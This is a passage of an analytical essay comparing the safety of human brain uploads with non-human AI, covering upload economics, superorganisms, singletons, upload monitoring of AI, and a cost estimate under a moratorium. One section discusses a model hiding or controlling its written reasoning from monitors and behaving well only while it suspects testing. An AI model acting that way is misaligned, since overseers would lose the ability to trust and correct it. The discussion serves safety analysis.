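No mind with that much power would be perfectly safe, so an upload should be compared with the AI that developers would otherwise build. Wyeth considers the danger from badly aligned people much smaller than the danger people already face from unaligned AI. Nearly every human would be appalled by the death of everyone on Earth, and nobody can be as confident that a trained AI would be.

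*3. Uploading* reaches the opposite conclusion, that uploading is more dangerous than AI unless an aligned superintelligence keeps order. It argues that even most of the uploads would suffer, because they would lose to whichever of them improved fastest. The post is persuasive about the danger of an unregulated race between uploads, but it doesn't show that AI is safer. It compares the sort of person who might win such a race with an AI that has "the morals of an angel", which nobody knows how to build. A fairer comparison would be between carefully chosen uploads and the AI that companies are likely to build under commercial pressure, and the uploads would probably have better motives. Their worst cases may be worse, though, because an upload might hold a grudge against people or want to see them damned, while an AI that cared nothing for people might kill them all but would have neither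 motive.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* questions whether even a perfect, unaltered emulation would be more trustworthy than a language model. It points out that trained networks have advantages in inspection and testing. Its author also doubts that humans are especially trustworthy, and doubts even more that they would stay so in circumstances as strange as an upload's. The memo adds that language models already contain a rich model of human values because they learned from human writing. That is true, but an AI could understand what people value without caring about it, as a confidence trickster does.

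The advantage in inspection may not last. One way to monitor a language model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A more capable model might solve hard problems without writing much down, or might be able to control what its written reasoning shows.

Extensive testing is also less informative if the system suspects it is being tested, and language models' outputs sometimes express that suspicion. Bradley and Saad point out that a mind that knows it is in training could behave well just to be released, much as a prisoner can obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. Suspicion makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that a model would behave worse elsewhere. An upload would have the same suspicion, and would know from the start that its makers were afraid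 of it.

An upload would still be hard to inspect. Operators could record every simulated neuron, but nobody can read a person's intentions from such a record, and an upload would not write out its reasoning unless it chose to. The memo is therefore probably right that language models are better tested and easier to inspect, though their lead in inspection could shrink as they become more capable. The case for trusting an upload depends more on the life its original led, which gives some evidence of how that person acts when nobody is running an experiment. That history would be most informative while the upload was still close to human ability, and much less so once it was superintelligent.

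Developers could narrow the gap in testing only by treating an upload as they now treat language models, which they run through the same staged temptation thousands of times, erasing the results and adjusting the model until it behaves. Testing an upload that thoroughly would mean treating a person much as the company treats Emma. Bradley and Saad argue that some future language models may deserve moral consideration too, in which case developers could not test those models so freely either.

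## What would competition among uploads do to human values?

If no single upload can overpower the others, the world doesn't have to depend on one person's conscience. But uploads that share power may have to compete for the computers they run on. Many of the things people value take time or money, so an upload that gives them up can work for less.

### Why wages would fall

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from somebody willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have no possessions, spouse or job, but it would have all her skills and could start work at once. She may agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even if it has to start out in debt for its own computer.

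Suppose the computer that runs each copy rents for $10 an hour and contract lawyers earn $50. (At the $40,000 an hour estimated for an early upload, nobody would hire one for this work, so the argument applies only once hardware is thousands of times cheaper.) Each copy earns $40 an hour more than it costs to run, so lenders will want to finance more copies. Wages fall as the number of lawyers grows. In the table, they fall by a third each time that number doubles, a rate chosen for illustration.

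| Lawyers | Hourly wage | Left after hardware | Total hourly wages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $50 | $40 | $50,000 |
| 2,000 | $33 | $23 | $67,000 |
| 4,000 | $22 | $12 | $89,000 |
| 8,000 | $15 | $5 | $119,000 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $0 | $158,000 |

Copying stops at about 16,000 lawyers, when one more could barely pay for its computer. Total wages have tripled, but almost all the money now goes to whoever supplies the hardware and power. Hanson therefore thinks people who never upload could do well if they own shares in the companies that house uploads and lend to them, because their investments could bring in more than they lose in wages. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called this a "very comforting vision", because uploads would dominate biological humans only as employees dominate shareholders. People who own nothing would have no investment income to offset their lost wages.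 Hanson suggested taxing uploads and copying to compensate those who would otherwise lose.

Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves for such low pay. If 999 lawyers insist on $30 and one accepts $10, copies of that one will fill the market. *The Age of Em* estimates more loosely that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, so if a computer cost $10, the wage might be as high as $40. Governments could prevent the fall by limiting copying worldwide, but that would require strong surveillance.

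### Whose values would spread

Human values normally evolve slowly, because a generation takes decades and children differ from their parents. An upload could copy its whole personality in moments, so copying alone could completely change the population's values. Hanson therefore expected the most common values to become those of the few early uploads most willing to work for little and most attached to life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

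Hanson expected evolution to favour uploads whose choices earned their line of copies the highest long-term return. He did not expect it to favour misery or reckless copying. Uploads who copied themselves just for company would multiply for a while and then run short of money. The winners would take as much leisure as kept them productive and give up what he calls "frills". The desire for children might be the hardest to change, but raising a child would be a poor investment when companies could copy a trained adult.

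Even a modest advantage would eventually be decisive if it lasted. Suppose one lineage, all copied from the same person, holds 1% of a market, and its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) rise by 10% each business cycle. After 49 cycles it holds just over half the market, and after 97 it holds 99%. If each cycle lasts a month, this takes about eight years. With an advantage of 1% per cycle, reaching 99% takes 924 cycles. The advantage might shrink if rivals copy the lineage's methods or find work at which it is no better than they are. But if the advantage comes from working every evening, rivals can copy it only by giving up their evenings too.

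The strong claim about uploading holds only if competition doesn't erode uploads' values. Hanson is fairly optimistic about a world of uploads, but even he expects competition to change which values prevail. He thinks most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Clan members would work perhaps twelve hours a day and love their jobs. They would be poor, but their poverty would be unlike any that people have known, because they would live in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger or illness.

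### Uploads that accept deletion

Shulman argued that the most competitive uploads would form superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members would accept their own deletion for the group's shared aims. Some people already have values that would make this possible. A soldier willing to die once for her country might die a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on her commitments.

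Uploads that accept deletion are more productive because a copy that insists on living keeps using a computer. Suppose an uploaded lawyer does her best work at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her operators save a copy of her in that state. For each short job, they run a fresh copy for an hour, delete it, and give its computer to the next one. Clients always get her at her best, and no computer time is spent on her sleep. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An upload that cared about its own survival would rather escape at the end of the hour than be deleted.

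A superorganism could also run experiments that other uploads would refuse. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, make the best student the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain in the same way, as Mennen described with laboratory selection. Each round of experiments could increase the group's advantage, whereas using rested copies gives it a single boost.

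Deletion would also keep members loyal. Copies from one saved file start with the same motives, which operators can test in staged situations. Different experiences would eventually change those motives, but less so in a copy that accepts deletion after a short period of work. The group could therefore rely on its members without going to court. For example, if ordinary uploads received a valuable improvement, they might copy themselves until wages fell and its inventor earned almost nothing. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying, so the group could keep the profits and pay for more research.

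In a market where wages barely cover hardware, an upload that cares about its own survival might earn $10 an hour and spend it all on its computer. If a member of a superorganism does twice as much work on the same machine, it might earn $20. The superorganism can offer $12 an hour for the computer and still make a profit, but the first upload can't afford that. Unless it has savings, it stops running, even though nobody has attacked it or broken a law.

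A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind those that allowed them. Shulman thought an upload economy might double in size within weeks. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its output every four weeks while the one that bans them takes eight. After a year, the first country's economy would be about 90 times the size of the second's. The country with the ban would be under great pressure to lift it long before then.

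Shulman also imagined a conflict in which either of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who value their own lives would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could soon replace its members, so it might regard the losses as no worse than routine deletion. The example is a little too simple, because a third power could wait and then confront a winner with a tenth of its population left. Shulman also assumed that the winner would rebuild with the spoils of war, but it isn't clear what spoils a completely destroyed enemy would leave. Still, a country whose inhabitants don't mind dying would be harder to deter.

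### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are harder to maintain and less useful than Shulman supposed. Successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one animal's brain are better aligned than the members of its species, and a team is usually more united than a nation. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since two generals who want the same victory can still ruin each other's plans.

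Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As copies adapted to different jobs, their values might change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson thought Shulman was instead treating values as a small file that a group could store unchanged in every part of a large system.

Repeatedly returning to the same saved copy also throws away learning. Suppose one copy of the lawyer spends a year on shipping contracts and another spends it on patents. It may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the group keeps both copies, their values can drift apart, but if it keeps only one, it loses the other's expertise. Hanson also doubted that people could be made more loyal without some drawback. Evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else,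 such as mental agility.

Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits. A copy could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more. Hanson accepted that copies of one trained worker would coordinate somewhat more easily. He thought this might make organisations somewhat larger, but saw no reason to expect one the size of a civilisation.

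Hanson is convincing about the size of superorganisms, because a superorganism needs members that learn different things without becoming different people. But his forecast includes much of what makes Shulman's disturbing. In *The Age of Em*, most uploads at any moment are "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. They think of ending as choosing not to remember the task.

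Contracts may also work less well than loyalty at getting copies to end on schedule. A copy that agreed on Monday to end on Friday may change its mind by then, and someone would have to enforce the agreement. Hanson expected some selection for uploads who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need. His answer is weakest for rival states, because no court can reliably enforce a contract between two countries with weapons of mass destruction.

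### What if enjoyment doesn't pay?

Shulman's superorganisms are still made of human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered whether competition might eventually eliminate those too. In one scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to connect parts of one upload's mind to parts of another's. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. It then rents modules to put its thoughts into words and, finally, to run its personal life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and gradually lose out to their competitors.

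The result might be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. People don't usually think that a corporation feels pain beyond what its employees feel. Bostrom calls a world made up entirely of such unfeeling structures, however intelligent, "an uninhabited society".

In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but the most competitive way to live is constant drudgery. Humour, love, dancing, friendship and sport become rare or disappear because they take time away from work.

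Bostrom suggests that play and art may have survived evolution partly as advertisements, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. Uploads wouldn't need to attract mates to reproduce, and they could prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them. So the survival of play and art so far doesn't show that they would be useful to uploads.

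Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence, but he does not claim that either scenario will happen. Minds like ours might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, for instance if a language module worked well only with the mathematics module it had developed alongside.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought simpler changes could have nearly the same effect. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he suggested that employers could simulate stimulant drugs in only the parts of the brain where they help. An upload would have no body for the drugs to damage, and if they harmed its mind, the employer could restore a backup. Employers could also suppress sexual desire and control the brain's reward centres, so that uploads wanted only to do the task in front of them. Even if 99% of people found this horrifying, employers could copy the other 1%.

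Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers get more done if they take breaks, a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships. He pointed out that Alexander, who combined a demanding job with long and careful writing, was the sort of person an upload economy would want to copy. But Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances.

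This is a good reason to expect long-lived uploads to keep much of their humanity at first. It applies less to spurs, since an upload that starts fully rested and ends an hour later hardly needs a break. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that research into making uploads more efficient would be very profitable, because an upload that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry.

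Hanson expects the changes to be limited because brains are hard to redesign. In the opening of *The Age of Em*, he writes that uploads "think and feel like humans", and that almost all would have psychological features near the normal human range. He thinks they are more likely to lose some interest in art, sex or parenting than to lose a major human capacity altogether. The most deeply rooted features would last longest, including those that support social life and that humans share with most mammals.

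Uploads would also prolong human influence through the world they built. Hanson argues in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that work, trade and politics would stay suited to human minds longer if uploads arrived before ordinary software replaced most workers. Uploads would be better than biological humans at taking brain emulations apart, so later software would inherit more from human minds.

However, Hanson measures "longer" by how much the economy grows and technology changes. He thinks the early upload era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, though it would feel like millennia to uploads running at a thousand times human speed.

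Human values might also survive if the people who hold them are patient. Shulman argued this on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), by imagining two civilisations spreading through space. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as single-mindedly at first, then turn to happiness once there is nothing left to claim. Carrying the instructions for this later change might slow their probes by one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, the competition would end before such a small delay mattered.

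Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Uploads in a labour market could try the same strategy by working as hard as their joyless rivals and saving their enjoyment for later. But a labour market has no equivalent of the last galaxy, so they might never enjoy themselves unless somebody ended the competition.

### Ending the competition

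Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could reliably stop competition from eliminating minds that enjoy life. Software can prevent random copying errors, but uploads would still learn and change. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure if it meant having more copies of themselves. He therefore proposes that a government tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy life, so that they could afford to keep running.

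Private generosity might not be enough. A million people may all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. A single country that paid the subsidies would become less competitive than its neighbours, and it might drop the policy once it foresaw this. A singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no competitors. Bostrom says it could take many forms, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that enforced itself.

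Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton with terrible values more likely but could also help to end the competition. A superorganism could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with billions of copies of one trusted person, and replace each copy before its loyalty changed. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Dictators today have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but a superorganism could choose a soldier who wouldn't refuse and copy him. It could also use this power to enforce a liberal constitution and keep everyone from building weapons of mass destruction.

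Superorganisms might also create a singleton by agreement. Suppose two hostile countries, each governed by copies of a different person, want to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams containing copies of both people, protected by a program whose code everyone can read. Any member could warn the world of a violation, but messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide secrets in them. Operators would regularly restore the team to an earlier saved state, so the inspectors would forget whatever else they had seen. If more countries joined, the arrangement could grow into a world government.

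This is an ingenious solution to an old arms control problem, but it would fail if one side could secretly tamper with the software. It might also come too late. Shulman warns that competition could give uploads quite inhuman values before they stopped competing, and their singleton might then protect those values. He recommends choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads carefully, so that any superorganisms descended from them start with benevolent aims.

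Hanson thinks preserving today's values would do too much harm. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post, he argues that it would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and that such a civilisation might slowly "rot". Bostrom also accepts that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, but he argues that it could be a fairly minimal government that allowed experiments and intervened only when one turned dangerous. That is possible, but a government strong enough to stop every competitor could also do much more, and nobody outside it could force it to stay minimal.

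### Which outcomes would be catastrophes?

Hanson's early upload economy would be very strange, but probably not an existential catastrophe. Many people would hate to see trillions of copies of a thousand workaholics running the world. But if the uploads find their lives worthwhile and can still change how they live, most of humanity's potential remains. The outcome would be much worse if the uploads took biological people's property and left them to die.

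Superorganisms whose members accept deletion could still build a good future if their shared aims include good lives for others as well as themselves. If they want only to grow, they are Shulman's Locusts, and their permanent victory would waste nearly all the value the future could have had.

The Mindless Outsourcers would be a catastrophe on almost any view that values conscious life, and permanent drudgery would be a catastrophe even if everyone were conscious. It may be hard to tell the drudges from Hanson's contented workaholics, since an employer who controls an upload's reward centres could make it enjoy anything. Alexander admits that uploads who happily work eighteen hours a day are hard to object to on utilitarian grounds, but he would still defend his own values against such a future.

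Bostrom would also count it as a disaster if people with rich lives survived but controlled an ever smaller share of the world's resources. They might live very well and notice nothing wrong, but the rest of the resources could have supported good lives for others.

Although a permanent tyranny enforced by loyal copies would be an existential catastrophe, a singleton that protected people's freedom would not be, and it could keep competition from destroying what they value. But uploads would have to create it before competition changed them too much, and if Hanson is right about the speed of an upload economy, they might have only a year or two.

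## Could uploads stop or outcompete AI that is not copied from a human?

Even if uploads became superintelligent and stopped competing with one another, somebody could still build a powerful non-human AI. The uploads might build it themselves, since a mind designed from scratch doesn't have the limits of a brain. Uploading would eliminate the risk only if uploads prevented dangerous AI of this kind or were able to defeat it.

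### Two dangerous changes instead of one

The main difficulty, as Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that if uploads come first, the world has to survive two dangerous changes, the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of non-human AI. He expects mature AI to be more powerful than uploads, so if AI came first, uploads that arrived later would add little danger. 80,000 Hours repeats the argument and concludes that the total risk could be higher if uploads come first.

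Whether it is higher depends on how much safer uploads would make the second change. Let U be the risk from the arrival of uploads, A the risk from non-human AI in a world without uploads, and B the risk from non-human AI in a world that already has them. Getting uploads first is safer if

U + (1 − U)B < A

The second term includes (1 − U) because the world faces the second danger only if it survives the first. The table shows how low B would have to be if U were 5%.

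| AI risk without uploads (A) | AI risk with uploads (B) must be below | Cut required |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% |

The 5% is invented, but any fixed risk from uploads gives the same pattern. Uploading first is worth the risk to someone who expects AI to end in disaster, even if it helps only a little, but it offers little to someone who expects developers to manage fairly well. Bostrom therefore thought this route attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to handle AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of his argument for an online reading group, lists further conditions, including that such a person not be too worried about a world with several competing powers and expect the two technologies to arrive at around the same time.

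The forum claim needs much more than a pass in this table, because it requires both U and B to be practically zero.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) replied to Bostrom. Eth accepts that there would be two changes and that the second would be much more dangerous, but he still wants uploads first. He thinks U is small because billions of people with human-level intelligence already exist and none of them has taken over the world. He adds that brains are messy and hard to improve quickly, so people would probably have time to stop a dangerous upload. As for B, he accepts that a team of intelligent and ethical uploads might fail to make AI safe, but he thinks biological humans would be more likely to fail.

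That is a good argument if both teams have the same amount of time, but uploads could also bring the second change forward. If non-human AI were twenty years away at the ordinary pace of research, uploaded researchers working five times as fast might build it in four years, leaving governments run by biological people much less time to prepare.

Eth draws on Hanson's forecast that uploads would be more patient, make fewer mistakes and coordinate better than people today, all of which should help. But Hanson also expects fierce economic competition, and Eth admits that firms might then treat safeguards as optional. Markets might also favour uploads for their profitability rather than their ethics.

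The two risks are also connected, because the first uploads may build whatever comes next. Shulman (2012) points out in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that uploads could multiply very fast and create more capable successors. He writes that it would therefore be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population. A careless choice of whom to upload would raise both U and B.

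### Turning a lead into time

The best argument for going through uploads anyway comes from Salamon and Shulman's talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Anna Salamon gave the talk at a 2011 conference, when both were on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation (MIRI, 2014).

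Salamon and Shulman call emulation "not a stable state" because if human researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can design it faster. A world with uploads would therefore soon build AGI or find some lasting way to stop the research. It could end in extinction, a permanent tyranny, or a controlled or uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence. On this view, the important question is whether developing uploads first would make a good outcome more likely, and Salamon thought it probably would.

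Their main reason is that fast uploads would have more time to work on safety. The United States had the nuclear bomb four years before any other country. Salamon and Shulman calculate that if the leader in a future race had uploads four years before anyone else and ran them a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have four thousand years to design safety measures. In Bostrom's more extreme example, uploads running 100,000 times faster than people turn a six-month lead into fifty thousand years.

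With the 2026 estimate that an upload could run at no more than about five times human speed, the same leads look very different.

| Speed | Six-month lead | Four-year lead |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5× | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100× | 50 years | 400 years |
| 1,000× | 500 years | 4,000 years |
| 100,000× | 50,000 years | 400,000 years |

Twenty years is still a useful amount of time, but it is only sixteen more than a biological team would have.

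Extra copies can make up some of the difference. Two hundred uploads running at five times human speed would do 4,000 person-years of work in four years. They would need about 4 million of the AI chips used in the earlier estimates, a tenth of the forecast world supply at the end of 2026, and running them for those four years would cost about $280 billion. At $200 an hour, the same money would employ about 175,000 senior researchers for four years. The advantage of uploads is that all two hundred could be copies of one exceptional person.

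But many copies doing 4,000 person-years of work in parallel can't do everything one mind could do in 4,000 years, because some steps can't start until others are finished. Suppose a plan for safe AI requires forty years of such steps. Uploads running at a thousand times human speed would finish in about two weeks. At five times human speed they would need eight years, which is twice the lead, and adding copies wouldn't shorten it. Searching an AI system for faults is easy to divide among many workers, but developing a theory of how to build a safe one may not be.

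The calculation also assumes that the rival works at ordinary human speed. Suppose the rival is four years of human research behind, but has AI agents that make its research five times as fast. It would catch up in less than ten months, and uploads running at five times human speed would get only four years of thinking in that time. If both sides speed up equally, the uploads are no better off than an ordinary human team with a four-year lead.

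Some benefits described in the talk depend less on speed. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could prepare tests and institutions for uploads in advance. Uploads could live for a very long time, which might make them more careful about the future, and they would already have lived through one enormous technological change. These are plausible reasons to expect a modest improvement in B.

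Another suggestion is to have uploads watch the AI. Salamon argues in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that many fast copies would make it easier to monitor later, less humanlike systems. With present hardware, there would be too few uploads to do this. If 1% of the 2026 chip supply ran twenty uploads and 10% ran AI systems that used sixteen chips each, there would be 250,000 AI systems, or 12,500 for every upload. Even an upload that never slept could give each system only about 35 seconds of subjective time a day. Uploads could still investigate cases that automatic monitors flagged, as people can, but they could not follow everything the AI did.

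Salamon and Shulman hoped that computers would at least seem slower to uploads. They mention Yudkowsky's joke that the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls by one IQ point every eighteen months. Since uploads run on computers, faster machines would speed up the uploads too, and the AI programs they were studying would not seem to get any faster. This may not hold if the time chips take to exchange messages limits an upload's speed. Better chips could then speed up AI experiments more than they sped up the uploads supervising them.

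Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought uploads would be a safer route to AGI. The participants had chosen to attend an event about such technologies, and they voted long before today's AI existed for comparison.

### A company of uploads and its rival

The scenarios so far have given uploads a head start. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* asked which of two companies would win if uploads had no head start. Company A employs only uploaded humans. Company B builds minds from scratch, whether or not they resemble people. The commenter imagined B's minds as so clever that even John von Neumann and Richard Feynman would have found them a bit creepy. They can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. They can also split into several personalities and merge again, do advanced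 mathematics by intuition, and write complex software at the first attempt.

Company B's costs would be far lower. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. A leading AI model would produce about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) for a few cents. An upload would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour, so its document would cost roughly a million times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the upload's document might be better and the model might do a lot of unseen work before answering. But if the model wrote a thousand drafts and kept only the best, the upload would still cost about a thousand times as much.

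The memo also allows for AI models becoming much larger. If each copy of a future model needed a hundred chips, the hardware for one upload could run two hundred copies. An upload running at five times human speed would do the work of five people. Company B would therefore match Company A if each copy of the model did only a fortieth of one person's work.

Cheaper chips wouldn't help Company A much, because both companies could buy them. Company A needs a more efficient upload, perhaps a smaller network trained to imitate one. But the memo argues that a faithful imitation would inherit the brain's inefficiencies. Chemistry limited what evolution could build, and much of the brain does things unrelated to abstract thought. An engineer building an AI lawyer or programmer doesn't have to reproduce the parts that control digestion and balance.

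Company A might also make its uploads less human. At the workshop Wiley summarises, Tallinn raised the possibility of highly capable uploads that "aren't quite human", and asked what would happen if making uploads less human brought some other advantage. If it did, Company A could keep up only by gradually becoming a company like B.

Company A would do better to give its uploads ordinary AI tools. It could then sell the same cheap work as Company B and use uploads only where customers want a particular person's judgement. But it would have to make sure its AI tools were safe, which is the problem uploading was supposed to avoid. It would also need a reason to put uploads in charge, since biological people with the same tools would cost far less.

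Company B's victory would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Even if uploads could not compete commercially, they could still keep people safe if they were able to stop Company B from building anything dangerous.

### Could uploads stop Company B?

Wyeth offered the commenter several ways for Company A to win, the simplest of which is regulation. He suggested that reckless changes to a mind should be illegal and that governments could close Company B down. This could work if every country that might host Company B cooperated. But if governments can ban dangerous AI everywhere, they can do it without uploads. Uploads would help mainly as a substitute, because a ban is easier to accept if people can get much of what they wanted from AI more safely. An upload that costs $40,000 an hour is still too expensive to be much of a substitute.

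The ban would also need a careful definition. Company A's uploads can't become superintelligent without large changes to their minds, so the law would have to permit those changes and forbid Company B's. Regulators would have to decide how much a mind can differ from its human original before it no longer counts as an upload.

Wyeth also hopes that uploads will learn to improve themselves with almost no "alignment tax", the performance developers give up to keep a system safe. Company A would then need only a modest advantage at the start for responsible firms to come to control most of the world's resources. But the size of the advantage matters less than the growth rates. Suppose Company A starts with ten times Company B's capability and doubles it every two years, while Company B doubles every year. Company B catches up in less than seven years. Wyeth's own post makes this look likely,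 because he expects uploads to scale worse than ordinary AI and guesses the tax is more than a constant factor.

His other suggestions rely on force or the threat of it. Uploads might become intelligent enough to coordinate to restrain companies. They would also have their own reason to inspect large computers, since criminals could hold stolen copies of them there, and the same inspections might turn up illegal AI projects. However, inspectors looking for captive uploads would search for sites with thousands of chips, and somebody could run a copy of an existing AI model on eight or sixteen. Inspectors would be more likely to catch a company training a new model, which takes far more hardware than running one.

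Enforcement would also have to work for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. If it had a 99% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years would be about 39%. A failure would not necessarily be fatal, because the uploads might contain the resulting AI. But they could rely on that only if they were already more capable than it.

Finally, a small team of early uploads might carry out what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a single step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* discusses a similar hope, that a finished upload could make itself more intelligent "and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone". Neither that post nor Wyeth describes the act, though Wyeth thinks the uploads could work it out for themselves.

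Uploads might be able to stop or outcompete such AI if they were superintelligent. A few uploads of roughly human ability, thinking five times as fast as their opponents, probably couldn't disable every AI laboratory on Earth unless a powerful government helped them. The main difficulty with using uploads as guardians is that those more certain to stop dangerous AI would also be harder for anyone else to stop. If an upload could disable every laboratory alone, everyone else would depend on its conscience, and a superorganism would bring the same danger.

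Someone who thinks non-human AI is very likely to kill everyone could still reasonably support a pivotal act by uploads, while accepting that some risk would remain.

### Waiting for uploads under a moratorium

The 2026 memo argues that uploads are unlikely to matter at all while companies are free to develop AI. It predicts that human-level AI will come first, and that uploads would then be too expensive and too limited to influence what happened. Uploads become useful mainly if governments recognise the danger and agree on a global moratorium on further AI development that lasts long enough for somebody to build and use them.

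The memo estimates what a $100 million investment in uploading, made before human-level AI arrives, would be worth in that situation.

1. The money would bring uploads forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. Most early research would soon be out of date, because advanced AI could do it better later.
2. Arriving nine days earlier would raise the chance of getting uploads before the moratorium collapsed by about 0.3 percentage points.
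3. There is a 10% chance that uploads would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could.
4. If they would be, there is a 10% chance that international politics would allow a moratorium. Together these give 1%.
5. In such a world, having uploads before the moratorium collapsed would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points.

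Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million.

The second step needs a little mathematics. Suppose a moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and uploads take T months to build. Arriving Δ months earlier helps only if the moratorium survives until month T and then collapses within the next Δ months. The probability of that is approximately

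hΔe^(−hT)

If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, this probability peaks at only about 0.9%, when the moratorium lasts a year on average. If the moratorium lasts ten years on average, the probability falls to about 0.2%, because uploads will probably arrive in time anyway. If it lasts three months on average, the probability is also about 0.2%, because the moratorium will probably collapse before uploads are ready either way. The memo uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

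If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a three-in-a-million reduction in risk would save 24,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. According to the memo, the investment is still probably not cost-effective. Larger investments look worse, because a billion dollars is expected to save only half a month. A $10 million investment does better per dollar and might be worthwhile.

The result depends most on the estimate that the money would bring uploads forward by nine days. If it could bring them forward by six months, from month 18 to month 12, the chance of beating a collapse could be as high as 15%, nearly fifty times the memo's figure. The nine-day estimate rests on the view that learning the update rules is the slowest step, and that nobody can do much of it without very advanced AI. Someone who thinks neuroscientists could make real progress on the update rules now should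 reach a much more favourable answer.

The result also depends heavily on the two 10% figures, which are guesses. Raising both to 50% would multiply it by 25. The political guess may be easier to revise, since governments could become much more willing to halt AI after a serious accident. The other depends on whether a copied person would be more trustworthy than the best available AI, or than biological people using it, and nobody has been able to test that.

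The estimate is about the value of spending money now, so a poor result doesn't show that uploads would be useless. In the 1% of scenarios where uploads are useful and a moratorium exists, the memo assumes that uploads reduce risk by 10 percentage points, which it calls generous. If the risk in those scenarios were 30% without uploads, it would still be 20% with them.

In that world, governments rather than uploads have stopped dangerous AI, at least for a while. Wyeth doubts that a very long pause is possible, because enforcement gets harder as computing power gets cheaper and more people can afford to break the rules. But a team of uploads could use the pause to work on making AI safe, so that the moratorium could end safely. If uploads ran at five times human speed and were available from the end of the first year, a ten-year moratorium would give each of them 45 years to think.

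## Could uploading arrive before superintelligent AI?

A team of uploads could make good use of a ten-year pause in AI development, but only if they were ready near its start. Nobody can yet upload even a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

### From worms to humans

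To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model fitted to both. The table shows progress on the maps and models as of late 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring scanned | What the best models do |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All of it, in about ten worms | Crawl in a realistic zigzag and react to simple sensations |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All of it, in both sexes | Predict how some neurons respond to sugar or touch |
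| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | Simulate part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth | Run 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

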